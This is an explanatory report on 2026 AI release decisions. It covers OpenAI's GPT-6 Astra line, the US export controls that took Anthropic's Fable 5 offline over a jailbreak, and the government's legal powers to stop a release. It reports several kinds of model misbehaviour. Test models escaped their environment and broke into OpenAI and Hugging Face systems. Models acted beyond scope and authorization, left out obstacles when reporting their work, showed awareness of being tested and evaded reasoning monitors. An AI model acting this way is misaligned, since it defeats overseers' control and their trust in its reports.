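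Some cybersecurity customers received the model on 3 September, and other paying customers were to follow. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The general version refuses advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reported that OpenAI planned to ease restrictions for vetted specialists over time, through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic's arrangement was much the same, but it waited two months to sell a restricted version to the public, while OpenAI did so almost at once.

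OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also flag customers' legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a person using ChatGPT may have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. Accepting these interruptions was a commercial sacrifice, because the product's main attraction is long, unattended work.

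OpenAI's leadership decided whether to release Astra. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that safety had to become the top priority at this level of capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it was still uncertain how a new model would behave once released, and said the company had to be willing to slow down when it was not confident enough in safety.

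OpenAI published the evidence on launch day. Its summary reported that Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at handling dangerous requests safely and at answering harmless ones. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the detailed document behind that summary, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It explained which of its tests of the model's behaviour it had built after training, and cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI also told readers to weigh the results alongside evidence of "evaluation awareness", meaning that the model can notice when it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for adding this, but customers already had the model by then. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's verdict on Astra's hacking ability with a definition published in April 2025,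 but they had no comparable definition for the safeguards.

### One update shelved, the next one released

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September for a different kind of reason. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The worry was an agent that does things its user never asked for. That fault does not fall under any of the three kinds of ability in OpenAI's framework, although the framework does call for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. The decision reads like a manufacturer's judgement that a product was not good enough. OpenAI cites no threshold in the explanation Bloomberg quotes, which leaves open whether the framework would have allowed the release.

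The delay left OpenAI without a new top model for nearly two months while it was competing with Anthropic for business customers, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Outsiders could not test the explanation because they had no access to the shelved model. It is at least plausible, since a company gains little by announcing that its newest product does not reliably stay within its instructions.

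GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes it mainly on performance and price, reporting that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The safety case is in the system card, which the AI blogger thezvi examined point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI classified the model as Critical for cyberattack and High for biological and chemical danger. It was also the first model OpenAI released externally that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI justified the release by saying it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security.

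The model's behaviour had improved less than one might expect after such a delay. On most tests of whether it does what people intend, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that the model had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests it refuses. This only partly fixed the problem, according to thezvi.

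OpenAI could still release such a model, because its framework does not require each model to behave better than the last. The weak point is honest reporting to users. OpenAI gave problems with this as one of its two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and on at least one measure of it GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been a large improvement on the shelved version, but the results that thezvi quotes don't show whether it was, because they compare it with GPT-6 Astra instead.

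The blogger praised OpenAI for admitting the self-improvement finding and for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly. He was much less impressed by the safeguards, which he called "not nothing" but did not expect to be enough if it mattered most. He also argued that an unchanged score is bad news, because the same result is less reassuring as models become more capable and better at spotting tests. This seems right, so a company that releases each model because it is about as safe as the previous one may be accepting more risk every time.

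OpenAI also had money at stake in the decision. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. There is no sign that either fact changed OpenAI's judgement, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the internal recommendation and the full test results, which OpenAI does not have to publish.

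### When a decision at release comes too late

All of these decisions concerned what people outside the company could use, but in July 2026 OpenAI models did harm while they were still being tested. They got past the limits of their test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. OpenAI has said Astra was not involved. According to Стандарт, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release played the main part in the incident.

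If that is correct, no release decision could have prevented the break-in, because nobody would ever have had to decide whether to release the model. A model can cause harm as soon as it can act on other computers, which may happen long before it becomes a product. During a test, developers give it tools and tasks to find out what it can do, and OpenAI does this with a version that almost never refuses. Customers get the same abilities, but with classifiers and monitoring in place. In that respect, a model can be more dangerous during testing than after release, and the safety of people outside the company depends on the barriers around the test.

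OpenAI's framework applies inside the company only to large-scale use of High models and the development of Critical ones. A research model in a test environment may fall under neither rule. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that the incident and the early evidence about Astra had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. It paused some model development for two weeks. Alabama opened an investigation, alleging a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards.

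Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed a series of incidents in which test versions of their technology gained access to other organisations' platforms. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable systems for a second time, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

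## What happened when the US government ordered Claude Fable 5 offline?

OpenAI and Anthropic made those decisions themselves, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department decided for Anthropic by placing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. The controls lasted 18 days. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

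| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw the model; the Commerce directive arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time; both models are offline by about 10 pm |
| 15 June | Talks at the Commerce Department end without agreement |
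| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### From Amazon's warning to the order

Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They changed their minds within days of the launch because of a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its cloud computing. Amazon's researchers had found that when they asked Fable 5 to read and repair a body of code, it would identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

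It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered information about the jailbreak to the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak during a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat it might pose to the financial system. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all developers. At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next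 morning, according to Axios, which did not name them or describe what they had found.

Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June. They had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Politico. In three calls that day, officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged Amodei to withdraw the model and work with the government on the problem. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw it, and the directive followed shortly afterwards.

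The two sides give different accounts of those hours. A senior White House official described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic say the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, offered no details of the threat and never proposed working together. If they are right about the times, the letter came nearly three hours after the deadline, which left some time to argue but very little to investigate.

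Anthropic knew roughly what the finding was. Amodei disputed its importance during the calls, and by that evening the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. But it apparently did not know why officials considered the finding a national security threat, which made their reasoning hard to answer.

The administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. Nobody could have built and tested a new safeguard in an afternoon, so in practice this was a request to withdraw. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model for a few days while it examined the evidence. A person familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A short voluntary pause would almost certainly have harmed the company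 less than the 18 days that followed, but Anthropic could not have known that, and it had no promise of when the government would let the model return.

### What the directive covered

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to a foreign national anywhere in the world. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) quotes passages in which he also extended the requirement to deemed exports, which include letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States. The order therefore applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, kept the requirement in force "until further notice" and explained how to apply for a licence. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

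He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. Lawyers soon questioned whether these laws apply to a model that customers use over the internet.

The order banned only foreigners from using Fable 5. The model went offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using the model, including with the jailbreak, while cutting off a British hospital. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model before it went offline.

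thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, argues that the White House knew this would happen. That is plausible, because a full withdrawal was what officials had asked for a few hours earlier. If so, they chose the nationality rule because export law offered it, and its wording says little about whom they were worried about. Officials may also have wanted to keep the models from foreign intelligence services in particular. Anthropic already blocked access from China, but a block based on location does not stop someone who hides where they are.

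It is harder to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model lacked the cyber safeguards that Amazon's technique bypassed, so if the jailbreak had been the only problem, withdrawing Fable 5 would have been enough.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new, since less capable models could find the same flaws. In its 30 June post, it also reported testing whether other models could reproduce the most worrying item in Amazon's report, the code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight that it tried could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

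Anthropic had been less forthcoming on the night of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and leaves out the exploit code, so a reader would have thought the finding milder than it was. But if a small, older model can write the same code, the conclusion that this jailbreak added little still holds.

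Some outsiders reached the same view. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to its contents. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the questions that defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought officials were alarmed by the model's ability to produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Such a demonstration can serve as a blueprint for an attack, but it also helps a security team protect its systems. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn these demonstrations into complete automated attacks.

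Stamos led an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, and SecurityWeek later reported more than 100. The signatories included security leaders from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos and a researcher at Nvidia. They argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders while attackers could still use other models, and asked for an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks.

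The signatories know the subject well, though many of them also use these models in their work and wanted them back. They wrote that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many signatories regularly use other models for the same work. If they are right, both the government's order and many of Anthropic's own precautions were unnecessary.

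Officials based their argument on what Anthropic had said about Mythos. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports a post in which Sacks said that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. White House officials had also heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he would not take the model down over a known weakness.

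Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had unlocked so far, while officials worried about what it might lead to. Their worry had some basis, since testers at the UK AI Security Institute had widened their own bypass within days. But a narrow bypass is weak evidence that a universal one is close, because every model has narrow bypasses. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

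The government's own testers may not have shared the alarm. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, part of the Commerce Department came to think highly of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as too weak. Nobody has published the NSA's assessment for comparison.

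Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt every new release. That would be true if the standard required models to have no narrow jailbreaks. But Lutnick's letter set no standard, and an administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached. If that was the test, it would have affected few other models in June. But on 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

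Few people outside the administration seem to have defended the order without reservation. Much of the defence concerned Anthropic's conduct. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the warning, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thought the government might well be overreacting, but held Anthropic partly responsible because it had lobbied harder than anyone for officials to take the dangers of AI seriously. Anthropic's conduct may explain the government's reaction, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak was dangerous, and an order to withdraw a product ought to depend on that danger.

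### Reasons the letter did not give

Officials gave reporters several other reasons for the order, including that the government needed time to harden its own systems. An official told Axios that, for the same reason, any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. This is a stronger reason for delay than the jailbreak, because it would apply even if no other jailbreaks of Fable 5 had been found. But it would also have applied on 9 June, when officials let the launch go ahead. The announcements about lifting the controls don't mention any hardening, so it is unclear whether the government finished that work in 18 days or stopped treating it as a condition.

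Another reason was the list of organisations using Mythos. Several weeks before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic gave the administration the names of 111 organisations that were to receive access, and officials approved them. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had it. In The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, two White House officials said Anthropic took days to identify the additional organisations. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off its access. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the company's name. SK Telecom, the company identified in some news reports, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

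By this account, officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA were already pushing for export controls before Amazon called, while others in the administration advised against such a drastic step. That would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 and came so quickly. It would also mean that, in the calls on 12 June, Amodei was arguing about a single jailbreak while some on the other side saw it as the latest in a series of lapses. The person close to Anthropic says that the administration first threatened export controls that Friday. If so, the company had no chance to answer the larger complaint before being penalised for it.

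According to anonymous sources, the government also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. Semafor reported this suspicion, but accounts of its report differ. According to Nolan, the group was suspected of using the jailbreak that Amazon found. According to Tom's Hardware, it was suspected of getting into Mythos, and might copy the model's abilities. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access when it discussed the jailbreak. Solid evidence of either would be the best justification for acting within hours, but a government might have good reason to keep such evidence secret.

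Some critics suspected the order was revenge, because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over an earlier dispute. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against the company or extreme caution about national security. Sacks said the past disputes had nothing to do with the order. The reported split among the agencies suggests that some officials had real security concerns, but they could also have had a grudge.

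On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick about many of these points. The 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) cover the factual basis for the order, the tests behind it and who carried them out. The members also asked when officials first raised their concerns, whether they gave Anthropic a chance to respond, and whether they had tested rival models against the same standard. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, where the administration could have explained itself to Congress without making intelligence public.

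The government never published the basis of the letter. After the controls ended, an analysis by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, noted that officials had disclosed no specific threat. There is a fair amount of evidence about the jailbreak, mostly from Anthropic, so outsiders can judge it, but they cannot tell how much it contributed to the decision or whether there was secret evidence that would have justified the decision.

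### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day they met officials and CAISI researchers at the Commerce Department, with Lutnick joining by phone from the G7 summit in France. The talks failed because the administration still believed people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and access Mythos's abilities, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reported that the Commerce Department was willing to restore the model if Anthropic resolved the jailbreak concerns, but the two sides disagreed about whether the concerns were valid.

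Nobody outside the talks knew what would resolve them. Some press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Axios, quoted in Willison (2026), cited a source close to the administration's thinking who said the outcome might instead depend on a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The choice of negotiators suggests that attitude played some part. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

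Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 first. In a letter of 26 June, he let Anthropic give it to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick said nothing about Fable 5. The more dangerous version returned before the safer one, which makes sense if the government cared most about who had access, because it could check a list of 100 institutions but not hundreds of millions of customers. The government had also taken over Anthropic's decision about who could use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

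Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the new safeguards, but the 99% figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

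The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the fix mainly blocked more of that work for paying customers. If officials were right that it pointed to something worse, the inconvenience may have been justified. Either way, the government accepted a safeguard that sometimes fails rather than insisting on one that nobody could bypass.

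Lutnick's letter of 30 June, described in Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, cites three commitments by Anthropic:

- It will look for security risks proactively and address them.
- It will cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It will report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic announced more detailed plans of its own. It would give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, and set aside computing power for government research. It also promised 24-hour monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks.

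The directive concerned two models and, as far as anyone outside could tell, one jailbreak, but by the end Anthropic had promised to cooperate on models it had not yet built. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that made such cooperation voluntary. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and may have been happy to do more. But it could hardly refuse these terms while its best product was off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

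Lutnick can restore the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The company would struggle to tell when it was at risk of this, because phrases such as "proactively detect" set no measurable standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of falling behind foreign rivals, though no official said so. The new classifier, the promises, the checked list of partners and the political pressure all came within 18 days. Without published criteria for lifting the order, another developer in the same position could not tell which of these it would need.

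## Which legal powers can the US government use to stop a release?

When the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in June 2026, no federal law gave an agency specific power to block the release of an AI model. Officials relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. They might also have tried emergency economic powers, the Defense Production Act, or the government's power as a customer. The government can use any of these powers to put heavy pressure on a developer, but none clearly allows it to stop the American public from using a model.

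### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes the president's authority under ECRA as broad and notes that, unlike earlier export control laws, the act has no expiration date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations.

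Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. Moving it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to a new user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" and counts as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

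BIS can require a licence for these transactions by publishing a rule for everyone or by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Fable 5 directive was also an "is informed" letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies two legal grounds in it.

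One such power comes from a section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, in the U.S. Code, sets out the procedure. Several government departments work together to identify these technologies, with a period for public comment. The Commerce Department then controls their export, and the Code explicitly lets it start with an interim measure, such as a letter to one company.

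It is doubtful that Commerce followed these steps. In June, four House members asked whether it had, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. At a July hearing, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He explained that other departments review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. He may be right, but this does not explain how Fable 5 became an identified technology.

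The other ground was a rule about military intelligence. BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the model's reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for using this rule. But the directive covered foreigners from every country, and the firm knows of no precedent for applying the rule so widely. The government could reply that a spy can pose as a customer from anywhere. Axios reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before it partly lifted the controls, which suggests that it had a similar concern.

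### How far courts can review an order

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that law, agencies must usually consult the public before making rules, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted most of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) from both provisions. An earlier export control law had the same exemption, and in 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, called it unnecessary and recommended repealing it. Congress nevertheless included it in ECRA.

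A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the Commerce Department's legal powers. Those arguments are narrower because a judge would mainly ask whether Commerce was allowed to control the model at all, and might never consider whether the jailbreak was serious.

No court has ruled on the Fable 5 directive. Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the law on economic emergencies, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

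The government can often avoid a ruling by lifting a restriction, because courts generally don't decide disputes that have ended. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas about computer files for printing guns, the government asked the court to dismiss the claims because the State Department had stopped controlling exports of the files. An order that lasts 18 days can do a great deal of damage and end before a judge considers whether it was legal.

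### Is using a model through the cloud an export?

The answer depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model through a website never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that it could cut off access for some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

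Some of a model's answers might also qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Detailed instructions for a cyberattack could arguably count. But the Commerce letter restricted the models as a whole. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not refer to particular answers or identify the controlled items they might help someone build.

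The remaining question is whether BIS can restrict access, which is what the directive cut off. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the firm wrote in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and this suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

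Commerce could argue that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because a competitor that sends it enough questions can copy some of its abilities through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program, but giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

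The comparison is helpful but may understate the government's case, because Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities through distillation. But this risk would justify limits on mass querying better than a ban on every foreign user.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gives a simpler defence of the order. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious response was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, but it assumes that BIS had the power to stop access. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. On the evidence since then, the directive's legal basis was weakest for blocking remote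 use, which was also its main effect.

### Published weights

The Export Administration Regulations do not cover software that has been published. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exception for Fable 5. The exception seems a poor fit, because customers could use the model but not obtain a copy. It fits open weights much better, since anyone can download them.

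BIS would therefore struggle to control weights that are already on a public website, and a ban would do little about existing copies. Its position is stronger while the weights are still unpublished technology. It could send the developer a letter then, but the developer could reply that publication would take the weights outside the regulations. No court has settled whether that is true for AI models.

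The government could also narrow the exception for published material. The regulations already exclude some gun-printing files from it, so those files remain controlled even when someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar rule for model weights, but it would then have to defend the rule against free speech claims.

The R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This argument largely holds for published weights, but it is less convincing for a hosted model, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic took both of its models offline within hours.

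### Why a rule about foreigners can end American access

ECRA restricts exports, so it shouldn't apply to an American citizen using an American model at home. In practice, a developer can keep that person's access open only if it knows which users are foreign persons. It can't tell from location alone, because the term covers a French engineer in Chicago but not an American student in Paris.

Checking the nationality of every account holder would solve only part of the problem, because many people use a model through another company's product, which sends their requests to the developer through an API. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that internal tools and autonomous agents can also pass requests to a controlled model automatically. An American bank could break the rules if a foreign contractor used a program that called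 the model in the background.

Since mistakes can lead to criminal penalties, the developer's safest response is to switch the model off for everyone. The effect of an order therefore depends on whether the developer can verify its users. A company that could do so might have kept its American customers. If developers build user verification, BIS will find it harder to stop a domestic release with a rule about foreigners.

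### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for many US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block a wide range of transactions involving foreign countries or their citizens.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the government can restrict a service without showing that it is an export, as it must under export controls. The Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. The law would be well suited to keeping a model from named foreign governments, companies or criminal groups.

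IEEPA would be less suitable for stopping a release altogether. The law concerns foreign interests, so it gives the president no clear power over an American company's sales to Americans. The Berman Amendment also bars him from using it to restrict "informational materials". The *Harvard Law Review* essay says that Fable 5 and its answers arguably qualify, and Legion made the same argument in its lawsuit. The essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

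### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their training of very powerful models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

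These powers help the government obtain things or learn about them. An official could use the act to find out what an unreleased model can do, or to put defence agencies first in the queue for it. Using the act to keep a model off the market would be much harder. The president could try to allocate a model solely to defence users, but he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if it is scarce and essential to defence, and if defence needs cannot otherwise be met. A model is unlikely to meet these conditions, because a developer can serve it to the Pentagon and the public at once. The computing power that runs the model may be scarce, which is a reason to reserve some of it for defence work, but doing so would not make the model any less dangerous to the public.

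### The government as a customer

The government can also refuse to buy a product and tell its contractors not to use it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in letters dated 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company.

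The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, and the courts have so far reached opposite results.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
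| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: the court refuses to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August: the designation is unlawful | 25 September: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. She saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

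The D.C. Circuit relied on the wording of the other law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this required bad intentions. The majority disagreed and held that only Anthropic's actions mattered, whatever its motives (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would add others that interfered with military work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

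The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair procedure. It found that the failed negotiations, not Anthropic's public criticism, had caused the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court excused the limited procedure partly because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials object that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation four days before issuing the formal determination, and argue that he reached the conclusion before finding reasons for it.

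On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the designation stands until the court acts. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

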